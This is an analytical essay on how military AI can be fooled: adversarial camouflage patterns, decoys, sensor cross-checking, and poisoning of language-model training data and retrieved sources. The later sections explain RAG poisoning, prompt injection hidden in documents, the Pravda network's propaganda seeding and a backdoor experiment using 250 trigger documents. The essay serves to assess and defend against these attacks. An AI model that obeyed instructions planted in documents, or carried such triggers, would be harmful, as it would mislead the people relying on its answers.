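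Research on "physical" camouflage does not always show that a pattern would work in the field. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) ran its real-world test on 1:24 scale model cars, about 20 centimetres long. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed set of colours, closer to ordinary military camouflage, but expressly makes no claim that they would hide anyone in the field.

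### RAND's doubts

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied patterns meant to hide objects for the research organisation RAND in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They concluded that these patterns pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They attached patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a desert property while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). In computer tests, the patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they interfered with the detectors at 100 feet (about 30 metres), where the models mistook the Jeep for two objects. Much above that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer make them out.

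Height matters mainly because a higher camera captures each object in fewer pixels. In an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the 2021 roof sheet would shrink to about four pixels by three, too few for any detail. The car would still cover about 15 by 6 pixels, which may be enough to detect it. As height increases, a pattern on part of a vehicle therefore disappears before the vehicle does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fooling aircraft at realistic distances would take patterns at least the size of football fields, which an army could use only for targets that rarely move.

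That estimate extrapolates a long way from one Jeep and one camera. The 2021 patterns still had an effect at 40 and 60 metres, and the Chinese board at up to 100, so 30 metres isn't a general limit. But the RAND study's scenario has an aircraft at 25,000 feet (about 7,600 metres), and none of the outdoor tests comes close to that. On current evidence, adversarial patterns are a much bigger problem for detectors on small, low-flying drones than for detectors that search satellite images.

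The study also argues that even if a pattern worked in 99 percent of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes errors are independent from frame to frame. In practice, neighbouring frames show the pattern from almost the same angle and in the same light, so a detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The car could stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for a second. Software that raised an alert for every single-frame detection would also bring back the flickering false boxes that annoyed Maven's first users in Somalia.

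*VFACamou* (2026), which deals with camouflage for people, also notes that human observers easily spot such patterns. But armies use detectors because people can't look at every image, so an image of a garish sheet that triggers no alert may never reach an analyst. The pattern becomes a liability when someone has another reason to examine the area, such as a radio intercept.

### Cheaper ways to hide

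Zhang and colleagues argue that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective than computed attacks, but they compared the two on speech. A program that identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time dropped to 70 percent under a computed attack, to 56 percent with added static and to 32 percent when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. The comparison favours the simple methods, because the computed attack they chose was designed to fool software that transcribes speech rather than software that identifies speakers.

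The argument is still plausible for vehicles. A net or a stand of trees requires no knowledge of the detector and also hides the vehicle from people. To test the argument, researchers would have to film the same vehicle from the same drone, once under a net and once under a computed pattern. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes 303 pictures of military vehicles under foliage, nets and camouflage designed for several kinds of sensor. Most are close-ups taken from the ground with the vehicle clearly visible, so they are a better test of whether a model can tell vehicle types apart than of whether it can find a vehicle from the air.

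### When the base model is public

An attacker without access to a detector can build an imitation, compute a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern also fools the original. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters, using a small model that sorted tiny pictures of cars, dogs, ships and other objects. The model's accuracy fell from 73 percent on clean pictures to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. This suggests that secrecy gives little protection, although the attacker could alter every pixel, and the uniform image collection may have made the model easy to imitate. Zhang and colleagues still expected that building a good imitation could be difficult in practice, and they advised the Pentagon to protect its models and training data.

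Public base models reduce that difficulty. A base model is trained for general use, and other developers then retrain it for their own tasks. If a military detector starts from a public one, an opponent can download the same model and retrain it on similar images. Both the Adelaide and the Chinese experiments used detectors retrained from public base models. In one image collection, Long and colleagues' patterns suppressed 57.5 to 70.4 percent of detections on the detector each was computed for and 45 to 57 percent on the other detectors. But all the detectors had learned from the same aerial images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base model.

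*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested hull patterns on uncrewed boats and found weaker results for attackers. With full access to the model, the attacker made a small detector miss 6 of 33 boats and a large one miss 8 of 35. With partial access the miss rate was 18 to 29 percent, and with none it never exceeded 16.7 percent. A detector with a different internal design missed only 5 to 8 percent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that using an unusual design may protect a detector better than keeping a common design secret. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by as much as 22 percentage points. The patterns never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

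The spread of public models therefore weakens the part of RAND's case that relies on the attacker not knowing the model. It doesn't affect the argument about size and distance, because the Jeep experiment assumed the attacker had complete knowledge and the patterns still failed from higher up. Outsiders can't readily check how exposed Maven is, since the Pentagon's disclosure exemption covers the project's technology. Small drones are especially concerning because they fly within the range at which patterns work, and an enemy who captures one may also obtain its detector.

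### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers compute attacks on their own model and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Instead of the error on the original images, they minimise the error under the worst pattern they can find for each one:

min_θ (1/n) Σ max_P L(f_θ(x_i ⊕ P), y_i).

As before, θ stands for the model's settings, f_θ for its answer, y_i for the correct label and L for the penalty. The new part, max_P, is a search for the pattern that causes the largest penalty. The developers have to repeat this search each time they adjust the model, because the old pattern may no longer be the worst one. This slows training, and the model learns to resist only the kinds of pattern the search covers. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training with patterns placed where an enemy could really put them, both on the vehicle and around it.

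Zhang and colleagues showed how well retraining can work against a fixed trick. When they simulated a metal reflector on top of each vehicle in a set of radar images, a detection model's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its precision to 56 percent. They infer that an enemy can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it. But they retested the model with the same kind of reflector in the same position, and an enemy who learned of the retraining would look for a different arrangement.

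Suppose pattern A cuts a launcher detector's recall from 90 to 10 percent. The developers retrain the detector on images with pattern A, measure a recall of 85 percent and conclude that the problem is solved. An attacker who obtains the retrained model then computes pattern B, which cuts recall to 20 percent. A useful test therefore has to give the attacker the defended model, a description of the defence and time to search for a new pattern.

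Some defences look strong only because the attacker in the test doesn't know about them. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image before the model processed it, which made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent. This protection works only if the enemy can't reproduce the scrambling. Zhang and colleagues also suggest running detectors on each image at several sizes, arguing that a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them. That would make the attack harder, but an attacker who expects it can include those sizes when calculating the pattern, just as the formula for P* already includes changes of distance.

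Assuming a well-informed attacker is reasonable even when the real model is secret, because a successful pattern produces no alert and the defender may not notice that the model is no longer secret. Even a demanding test can overstate the detector's reliability, since testers who find no effective pattern may not have searched well enough. A better search could lower the recall they measure, so that figure is the most the detector can be expected to achieve against that kind of attack.

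## Decoys and improvised disguises

An opponent can also defeat a detector without computing anything. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested a robot's system for detecting people who approach a squad of soldiers. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and the system missed all of them.

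Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said they giggled the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that his smile was still visible. Neither article describes what the other three did.

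The story comes from one official's recollection, and eight attempts are a small sample, so the trial is more useful for showing how a detector can fail than for estimating how often it does. A detector with a recall of 31 percent against such tricks would still miss eight independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Two pairs of Marines acted together, so there were at most six independent attempts, and by the same calculation recall could have been as high as about 39 percent. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023.

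### Why a cardboard box was enough

For six days, nearly every person the system had to label was walking upright, so training rewarded it for responding to a head above shoulders and to alternating leg movements. Training did not require it to recognize a low, rolling shape as a person. Even if a somersaulting man stands out clearly from the ground, the system may give him too low a score to label him a person.

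The box hid every human feature. A sentry would still be suspicious of a box crossing a road, because boxes don't move by themselves, but a model that scores appearance can't take that into account. The fir tree may have been an even better disguise. If the training images included trees, they were part of the background, so training would have lowered the model's scores for detecting a person there.

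The Marines only had to guess what the detector's training images lacked, whereas computing an adversarial pattern requires a copy or imitation of the detector. If they had posed for those images themselves, as the story suggests, they were well placed to guess. An enemy would know less about the images, but it could safely assume that few armies train detectors on pictures of soldiers under cardboard boxes.

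Any human watching the video would have spotted the man with the tree, but someone reviewing only the alerts would have missed him because he set off none. An alarm that responded to any movement would also have caught him, but it would have gone off for every dog and wind-blown branch too.

Developers can use adversarial training to counter known tricks. Ed Raff, a computer scientist at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described it as the most effective approach at the time (Osborn, 2021). One of his colleagues gave the example of an enemy laying a large piece of cardboard on a tank. Retraining a model on pictures of tanks under cardboard may do little to help it recognize a tank under a carpet.

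### Two hundred false launchers

A disguise hides something real from a detector, and a decoy makes the detector report something that isn't there. A decoy usually has to fool the analyst as well, so it must be more convincing than an improvised disguise such as a Marine hiding behind a fir tree.

In the launcher example, the detector found 90 of 100 launchers and raised 199 false alerts, a precision of 31 percent. Suppose the enemy sets out 200 dummy launchers and the detector flags 80 percent of them as real. That adds 160 false alerts, and precision drops to 20 percent. Recall stays at 90 percent, since the real launchers are as visible as before.

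The fall in precision understates the harm. Given time, analysts can dismiss most of the 199 harmless lorries by looking closely, but the dummies are built to pass close inspection. If the analysts remove every lorry and no dummies, 250 apparent launchers remain, of which 90 are real. An air force with 100 missiles could have destroyed all 90 if there had been no decoys, but now it will hit about 36 of them and waste 64 missiles on dummies.

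Decoys can also be worth building when most of them fail. At hypothetical prices of $20,000 per dummy and $1 million per missile, the builder spends less than the attacker if more than one dummy in fifty draws a missile. An attacker that fires at a dummy also loses time and reveals where its aircraft or launch sites are.

### Kosovo, Ukraine and Iran

Decoys worked long before armies had AI detectors. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and footage from their aircraft seemed to prove it. Months later, a NATO team on the ground confirmed 93 tanks hit and only 26 completely destroyed, according to the national security site Just Security. The Serbian forces had used decoys, but they had also moved equipment at night, and the pilots were judging from high altitude. The figures don't separate these causes. Some of the 93 tanks must also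 have been damaged but not destroyed, so the gap between 93 and 26 is not a count of decoys.

A similar dispute arose during the 1991 Gulf War. US Central Command, relying largely on pilots' reports, estimated that air strikes had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions. CIA analysts found far less damage in satellite images, and the ground war showed that many of the tanks still worked. Human observers are therefore a lower standard for AI to match than one might expect, at least when they judge from the air.

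Since 2022 both armies in Ukraine have used wooden and inflatable decoy weapons. Ukraine built wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher to draw Russian cruise missiles, which cost far more than the replicas. A human drone operator can mistake such a replica for a real launcher. It is not publicly known whether Russian detection software also misidentified them, so these decoys are evidence that armies can be deceived, but not specifically that AI can.

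The US used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Iran deployed many decoys, including dummy missile launchers, and US analysts could not tell how many of the launchers US forces had hit were real, according to a New York Times report of 3 April 2026 on US intelligence assessments. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* summarises that report. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* also draws on it, and includes the Pentagon's claim to have struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks.

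Later US intelligence assessments found that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its pre-war missiles, according to a Washington Post report cited in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. In May, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said new assessments suggested that President Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage US forces could do to the missile sites. The Pentagon's acting press secretary, Joel Valdez, attacked such coverage and called the campaign "a historic accomplishment".

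The 75 percent figure doesn't measure how well the decoys worked, because Iran also hid launchers in caves and bunkers and repaired some underground sites within hours of a strike. Maven's detectors may have mistaken a dummy for a launcher, with an analyst agreeing, but an analyst may instead have found the dummy without them, or the location may have come from another source. The doubts in the April report concern what the strikes had destroyed, so they are little help in working out how each target got onto the list.

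O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A target list can run out because the launchers are gone or because nobody is finding the ones that are left.

Much of the popular evidence for Iranian decoys is fake. The National (2026) reports that a widely shared video of an inflating Iranian tank was generated by AI. So was a picture of fighter jets painted on an airfield that US forces had supposedly bombed, which Islam traced to Google's image tools in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. Social media users also claimed that a helicopter in a genuine-looking strike video was a decoy, but SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian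 Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation. The intelligence assessments are much stronger evidence that Iran used decoys, though the public has seen these assessments only through the press.

### Cross-checking between sensors

The main remedy for decoys is to watch the same object with several sensors over time. An inflatable launcher can look convincing in a photograph but give off no engine heat, and a wooden one reflects radar differently from a steel one. Neither sends radio messages to a headquarters, leaves deep tracks in mud or drives away after dark.

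An analyst can combine such clues by multiplying odds:

odds after the reading = odds before × P(reading | launcher) / P(reading | decoy).

The fraction compares how often a real launcher gives that reading with how often a decoy does. Once the analysts have removed the lorries, the odds that an apparent launcher is real are 90 to 160. Suppose a thermal camera detects what looks like engine heat in 80 percent of the real launchers and 10 percent of the decoys. It misses the other launchers because they have been parked for hours, and it picks up those decoys because the sun has warmed them. Finding heat multiplies the odds by eight, to 4.5 to 1.

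The enemy can respond by putting a small heater in each decoy. If 70 percent of the decoys look warm, heat hardly distinguishes a decoy from a launcher.

| Objects still under suspicion | Launchers | Lorries | Decoys | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decoys | 90 | 199 | 0 | 31% |
| With 200 decoys in place | 90 | 199 | 160 | 20% |
| After analysts dismiss the lorries | 90 | 0 | 160 | 36% |
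| Only those with engine heat | 72 | 0 | 16 | 82% |
| The same, with heated decoys | 72 | 0 | 112 | 39% |

With heated decoys, the thermal check raises precision by only three percentage points and still makes the army miss 18 real launchers. An army that kept trusting the check would also be overconfident, because it would expect four in five of its targets to be real. The enemy can also make real launchers look like decoys by parking them early and letting their engines cool, so that they fail the thermal check.

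Some decoys, such as the ADM-160, are small, expendable aircraft that imitate larger ones on an air-defence radar. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage which shows that US forces have been using ADM-160s around Iran. Analysts who watch for movement can also be fooled. *Not just missiles and jets* (Ynetnews) reports that before the first strikes on Iran, the United States and Israel set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets and staged movements of real armoured vehicles to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite images.

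Each improvement makes a decoy more expensive and harder to move. Painted frames are cheap, but fitting two hundred of them with heaters, metal skins and radio transmitters, and providing crews to move them at night, would tie up a good part of an army. Cross-checking is therefore worthwhile even when it can be fooled. However, it can take too long. Analysts can recognize a decoy because it has not moved for three weeks, but a commander hunting launchers that may fire within the hour can't wait that long.

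### How much a second or third sensor helps

In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, a Chinese team (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from combining sensors on a drone. They photographed a scale-model jeep, and metal and plastic models of tanks and missile vehicles, among vegetation, buildings and bare ground. They used a thermal camera, a camera that separates 25 bands of red and near-infrared light, and a camera that measures polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends partly on the surface they bounce off). A separate detector searched each camera's images. The system accepted an object if at least two detectors agreed on it or one was more than 75 percent confident.

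| | Best single camera (polarisation) | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 61.6% | 70.4% |
| Precision | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Mean average precision | 77.2% | 82.7% |

The three cameras together missed nearly a quarter fewer vehicles than the best single camera, but produced slightly more false alerts. Requiring detectors to agree usually lowers recall, but recall rose here, partly because each detector could report objects with confidence scores as low as 0.1, subject to confirmation by the others. The size of the gain is a little uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper gives the polarisation camera's mean average precision as 73.8 percent.

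This improvement is useful but modest, and the test doesn't measure resistance to decoys. It counted the plastic tank as a target to find, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the system mistook plastic for metal, which is the error a decoy is meant to cause. Scale models are also a poor test of thermal cameras, because a full-size tank that has just been driven has a hot engine. In one scene the thermal detector missed a metal model tank, which the team attributes to metal giving off little thermal radiation.

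Matching the images mattered more than the number of cameras. The system enlarges the boxes around very small objects to allow for errors in lining up the three views. Without that step, mean average precision fell from 82.7 to 26 percent, far below that of any single camera. Maven's positions in Ukraine were sometimes off by up to 50 metres. If an enemy parks a dummy 30 metres from a real launcher, an error of that size could match the launcher's heat or radio signal to the dummy.

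A second sensor can also fail for the same reasons as the first. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) tried six kinds of computed attack on models that recognise vehicles from above. A model trained on infrared images resisted two of them when the attack had been computed for another channel, but the other four defeated the models on most channels.

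Checking an object's appearance against its behaviour may be harder to evade. *When appearance and motion disagree* simulates explosive boats disguised as pleasure craft. The camera classifies them as pleasure craft, but a second check compares their speed toward the port with what is normal for such craft. When the boats headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h), this check flagged 94 to 95 percent of them. A check on speed alone flagged 12 percent, because many pleasure boats go that fast. Using both checks raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of ordinary traffic and 12.3 percent of real pleasure craft, which could mean many false alarms on a summer weekend.

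An attacker who knows about the check can approach at an angle. At 20 knots on a curving path, a boat closes on the port at only about 10 knots, and the check flagged 28 of 103 such runs. But a boat that keeps its closing speed below the limit from six nautical miles out needs at least 31 minutes to reach the port, which gives a patrol time to take a look. A late turn towards the port can still cut the warning to about a minute. The attacks were simulated and added to recorded tracks of civilian vessels, so these rates may not carry over to a real harbour, but they show how a check can be valuable even when it catches few attackers, because it forces them to behave like the vessels they are pretending to be.

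Someone also has to find out afterwards which targets were real. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He was talking about civilian casualties, but the point also applies to decoys. In Kosovo, a team on the ground took months to check. If analysts record a burnt-out dummy as a destroyed launcher, and developers add its picture to the training data under that label, the next version of the detector will be more likely to misclassify dummies of the same design as launchers.

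## False material planted in the sources that AI reads

An analyst who records a burnt-out dummy as a destroyed launcher accidentally corrupts a detector's training data. An opponent can do the same on purpose, and can also plant false reports among the documents that a language model uses to answer questions. The best-documented attempt is by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat its claims range from 5 to 50 percent, partly because the testers asked different questions.

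### Poisoned training data, planted reports and hidden instructions

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated material in the data from which a model learns. The attacker publishes the material where developers are likely to collect data. The developers copy it along with many harmless pages, and training adjusts the model to reproduce its patterns. The effect can last after the attacker deletes the page, and developers may have to retrain the model to undo it. Months can pass before a new model reaches users, so this method works better for falsehoods that stay useful for a long time than for lies about recent troop movements.

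An attacker can work faster by planting a report for a search tool to find. When a user asks about a truck near a certain village, the tool finds matching pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. A false report about the village, published in the morning, could be in the answer by the afternoon. Demos, a British think tank, calls this "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. The attack doesn't change the model, and removing every copy of the report ends the effect.

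Euronews (2025) describes a fake news report in the style of the Romanian outlet Digi24. It used AI-generated audio in which Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, called Moldovans a "flock of sheep". When researchers asked chatbots about the claim, six repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, document or image that a language model is likely to process. When a user asks for a summary of a document, the model receives the request and the document together. It has no fully reliable way to tell the user's words from the document's, so it may follow the hidden instruction. The instruction can take effect without the user knowing it exists, whereas a false report still has to convince the person who reads the answer.

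The harm depends on what the software is allowed to do. A model that only writes summaries might leave out an enemy unit, while one that can open files and send messages might leak the files. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports experiments in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account and researchers took over a smart home system. These experiments show that the technique works on civilian systems, but not that anyone has used it against a military one.

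### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training text. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared in its input, then produce gibberish.

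The team measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p_i ),

where n is the number of word fragments in the text and p_i is the probability of fragment i, given what came before it. If every fragment has a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. Ordinary prose has a much lower value because many words are easy to predict.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and a rise of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 word fragments, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share, so developers can't count on the size of the training data to dilute an attack.

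A likely reason is that the trigger phrase followed by gibberish appears almost nowhere else, so no clean document contradicts it. A false claim about a well-known war is different because the training data also contains many true accounts of that war. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. That goes further than the experiment, in which the team planted a reaction to a phrase rather than a belief.

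Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect faded slowly as they continued training on clean text. In another test, they retrained a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This may be the most relevant result for an armed force that adapts a commercial model with its own specialised data. Outside contractors often supply data for such retraining, and an opponent could infiltrate them, although the team notes that few researchers have studied how practical that would be.

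The figure of 250 makes the experiment look like stronger evidence about military systems than it is. The triggers made the models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. A trigger that made a summary omit one brigade would do more harm, but the team didn't try to plant one. It also didn't test whether its triggers would still work after the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the training data. The attacker must also get the trigger to the model later, for example in a document that the other side is likely to capture. All the models processed text, so the figure of 250 isn't evidence about detectors.

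Even so, the experiment shows why normal testing offers little protection. A poisoned model behaves like a clean one until its input contains the trigger phrase, so testers who don't know the phrase can run thousands of ordinary questions without finding anything wrong. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, has funded work on detecting such triggers. States have a motive to plant them, and *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should covertly poison its opponents' AI data.

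### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which the French authorities call Portal Kombat, consisted of about 150 websites in early 2025. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the sites mostly copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but most of its pages had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that the sites have no search function and a generic menu. This neglect of human visitors is the main reason to think that the network's operators publish for search engines and AI developers. John Mark Dougan, an American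 propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a US company that monitors misinformation, reported on a test of ten leading chatbots using 15 of the network's false stories. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and did neither in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

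*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate a month later. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four copies of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects on which few reputable sources have published, so a search returns whatever else exists.

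The choice of questions can produce such a gap even if the chatbots are identical. Let v be the share of test questions that fall into a data void, r_v the rate at which a chatbot repeats false claims on such questions, and r_c its rate on well-covered subjects:

overall rate = v·r_v + (1 − v)·r_c.

Suppose an AI system's error rate is 40 percent on obscure claims and 1 percent on others. A tester who asks only about obscure claims will report 40 percent, while a tester who asks about them in one question out of ten will report about 5 percent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who takes them for general error rates will think they contradict each other.

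Citations in the academic study followed this pattern closely:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Obscurity doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would be only 13 percent, well under half of NewsGuard's figure. The academic team tested fewer chatbots and asked them for a plain yes or no followed by sources, whereas it describes NewsGuard's prompts as designed to get round safety filters. By April, a search for the same claims could also have turned up coverage of NewsGuard's report, which would have partly made up for the earlier lack of coverage.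 NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed.

The academic study gives better evidence of what chatbots cite than of where their errors come from. Going by the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and it never cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The errors in the other 17 could have come from other websites or the models' training data, or the models could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues are right that they found little evidence of successful manipulation through training, but a one-day test could hardly have found much.

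### Why narrow questions matter for intelligence

Later tests fit the idea that obscure subjects are the main weakness. NewsGuard tested five claims from the network in January 2026, when it had grown to 370 sites, and found that chatbots repeated them about half the time, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*. Demos tested claims from a different, EU-sanctioned Russian outlet and found that 16.6 percent of answers could help spread them, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and reported the highest rate of all.

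| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers repeating or helping to spread claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, from famous to very obscure | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 5 claims from the Pravda network | About half |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from a sanctioned outlet | 16.6% |
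| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics in data voids | 70–71% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring differed between them. GDI, for example, counted contested claims as well as false ones. Old models also drop out of use, and OpenAI said one of the models Demos tested was no longer in service. German journalists who ran 30 queries found the Pravda network among the cited sources only twice, according to Centrum.cz.

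Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to see this propaganda, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. That conclusion is reasonable for someone asking why Russia invaded Ukraine. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published a small test in which ChatGPT and Copilot gave mainstream answers to a question like that.

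An intelligence analyst, however, routinely asks specific questions about poorly covered subjects. One of the study's narrow prompts was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy, and an analyst might well need to check a rumour like that. Reporters may not reach the site for days, and both armies have reasons to lie about what happened. Data voids are therefore normal in wartime intelligence, and an opponent can fill one with a single invented report before anyone else publishes.

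Whether a chatbot repeats a false story can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware reports that when journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine, it correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. An analyst who asks in the local language to get closer to events may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in English.

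A chatbot can also mislead without endorsing a false claim. In the academic study, some answers cited Pravda sites without supporting their claims, and about a third of those answers presented the claims as part of "conflicting reports". In an intelligence summary, that wording could make an invented event look like an open question, and an analyst might spend hours on it or request a satellite pass to settle it.

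### Fabricated satellite images

*Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) warns that AI can also produce satellite images of military deployments that never took place. During the 2026 war with Iran, an AI-generated picture seemed to show that US forces had bombed painted decoys instead of real jets. Nobody has publicly reported that a military analyst or an AI analysis system accepted the picture as real, but it shows that fabricated images can also make an enemy's strikes seem to have failed.

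An object detector can't prevent a fabricated picture from being treated as a record of a real place. If it marks a fighter jet in the picture, its label is correct, because the picture does contain something that looks like a fighter jet. The detector's confidence score doesn't measure whether the picture is real, and retraining the detector on more jets won't change that.

The better safeguard is to find out where the picture came from. A force that receives images directly from its own satellites is much less exposed to fakes than one that collects them from social media. Analysts can compare a suspicious picture with their force's own image of the same airfield on the same day, or ask the commercial supplier for the original file. This takes time, and cloud or a long gap between satellite passes may leave no image to compare with.

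### More useful and more exposed

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the value of military AI makes its data a target. Decision support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine reports from their own sensors and agents with commercial and open-source information, some of which opponents can write themselves. The more data such a system holds, Bresnick and Probasco write, "the more useful it is—and the more exposed". They add that an opponent who only means to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation. They illustrate the danger of mixing sources with a Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded, though nobody has reported planted material in that case.

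Evidence from civilian chatbots offers some support for this argument. After August 2024, developers gave chatbots web access and made them less likely to refuse a question, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Both changes made the chatbots more helpful on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. NewsGuard's general measure of false answers rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Some of that rise was probably due to fewer refusals, since a chatbot can't repeat a false claim when it declines to answer. By January 2026 the figure was still above 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

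Whether more data leads to more errors depends on how the system uses it. Suppose that each source has a 30 percent chance of containing a given true report, and that an opponent has a 5 percent chance of planting a given false report in each one. If the system accepts a claim that appears in at least one of n sources, it accepts the false one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

This is 23 percent with five sources and 40 percent with ten. The system could instead accept only claims that appear in at least two sources.

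| Sources and rule | True reports accepted | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sources, one is enough | 83% | 23% |
| 10 sources, one is enough | 97% | 40% |
| 5 sources, two must agree | 47% | 2% |
| 10 sources, two must agree | 85% | 9% |

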